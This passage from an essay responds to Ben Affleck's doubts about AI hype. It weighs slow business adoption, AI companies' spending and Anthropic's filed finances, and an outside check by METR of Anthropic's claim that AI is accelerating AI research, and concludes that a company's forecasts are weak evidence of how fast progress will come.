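Business results also show that adoption has far to go. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found no financial benefit from AI to American companies outside technology and no sign of faster productivity growth. If that is right, most employers gained little from AI in 2026 even though the models improved enormously. Affleck treated slow adoption and slowing technology as linked, but adoption can be slow while the technology is still improving quickly.

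Some parts of the film business have adopted AI faster. Netflix already uses generative AI widely in post-production, where a studio can add a tool to an existing job without changing how it makes films. A slow change can also still displace a business, as it did when Blockbuster's customers eventually left. Slow adoption gives screenwriters time to prepare, but they can't infer from it how much of their work will remain.

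### The money behind the forecasts

The sums involved make Affleck's suspicion about motives easy to understand. At a dinner in August 2025, Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars on data center construction", according to Fortune (2025). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on the sum of figures Fortune reported in October. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 total at about $410 billion.

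Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly but is much smaller than the spending it has committed to. Fortune reported from the company's securities filing that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and had an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company in that position needs investors to believe that its models and sales will keep growing very fast.

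Affleck was right that AI companies have a strong interest in bold forecasts. But if a company would predict rapid progress whether or not it was coming, its prediction is not evidence that progress will be either fast or slow. Judging the pace requires other evidence, such as tests by people who don't sell the models.

One claim in Anthropic's filing can be checked against outside findings. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, the kind of statement Affleck distrusts. Cotra (2026) compared that threshold with METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The check was not fully independent, because Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, but the outside conclusion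 was at least as strong as the company's own.

Some people inside the industry also say things that could cost it money. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to coordinate a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. An actual slowdown would delay the revenue needed to pay for the data centres, though a speech warning that a product is dangerously powerful may also advertise its power.

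The forecast Affleck mocked, that everything will change in two years and there will be "no more work", goes well beyond what these tests can support. It would come true only if employers adopted AI as quickly as laboratories improve it, and Altman has conceded that they don't. Affleck could have objected on those grounds without questioning anyone's motives. Because he has his own AI company, his motives are open to the same question.
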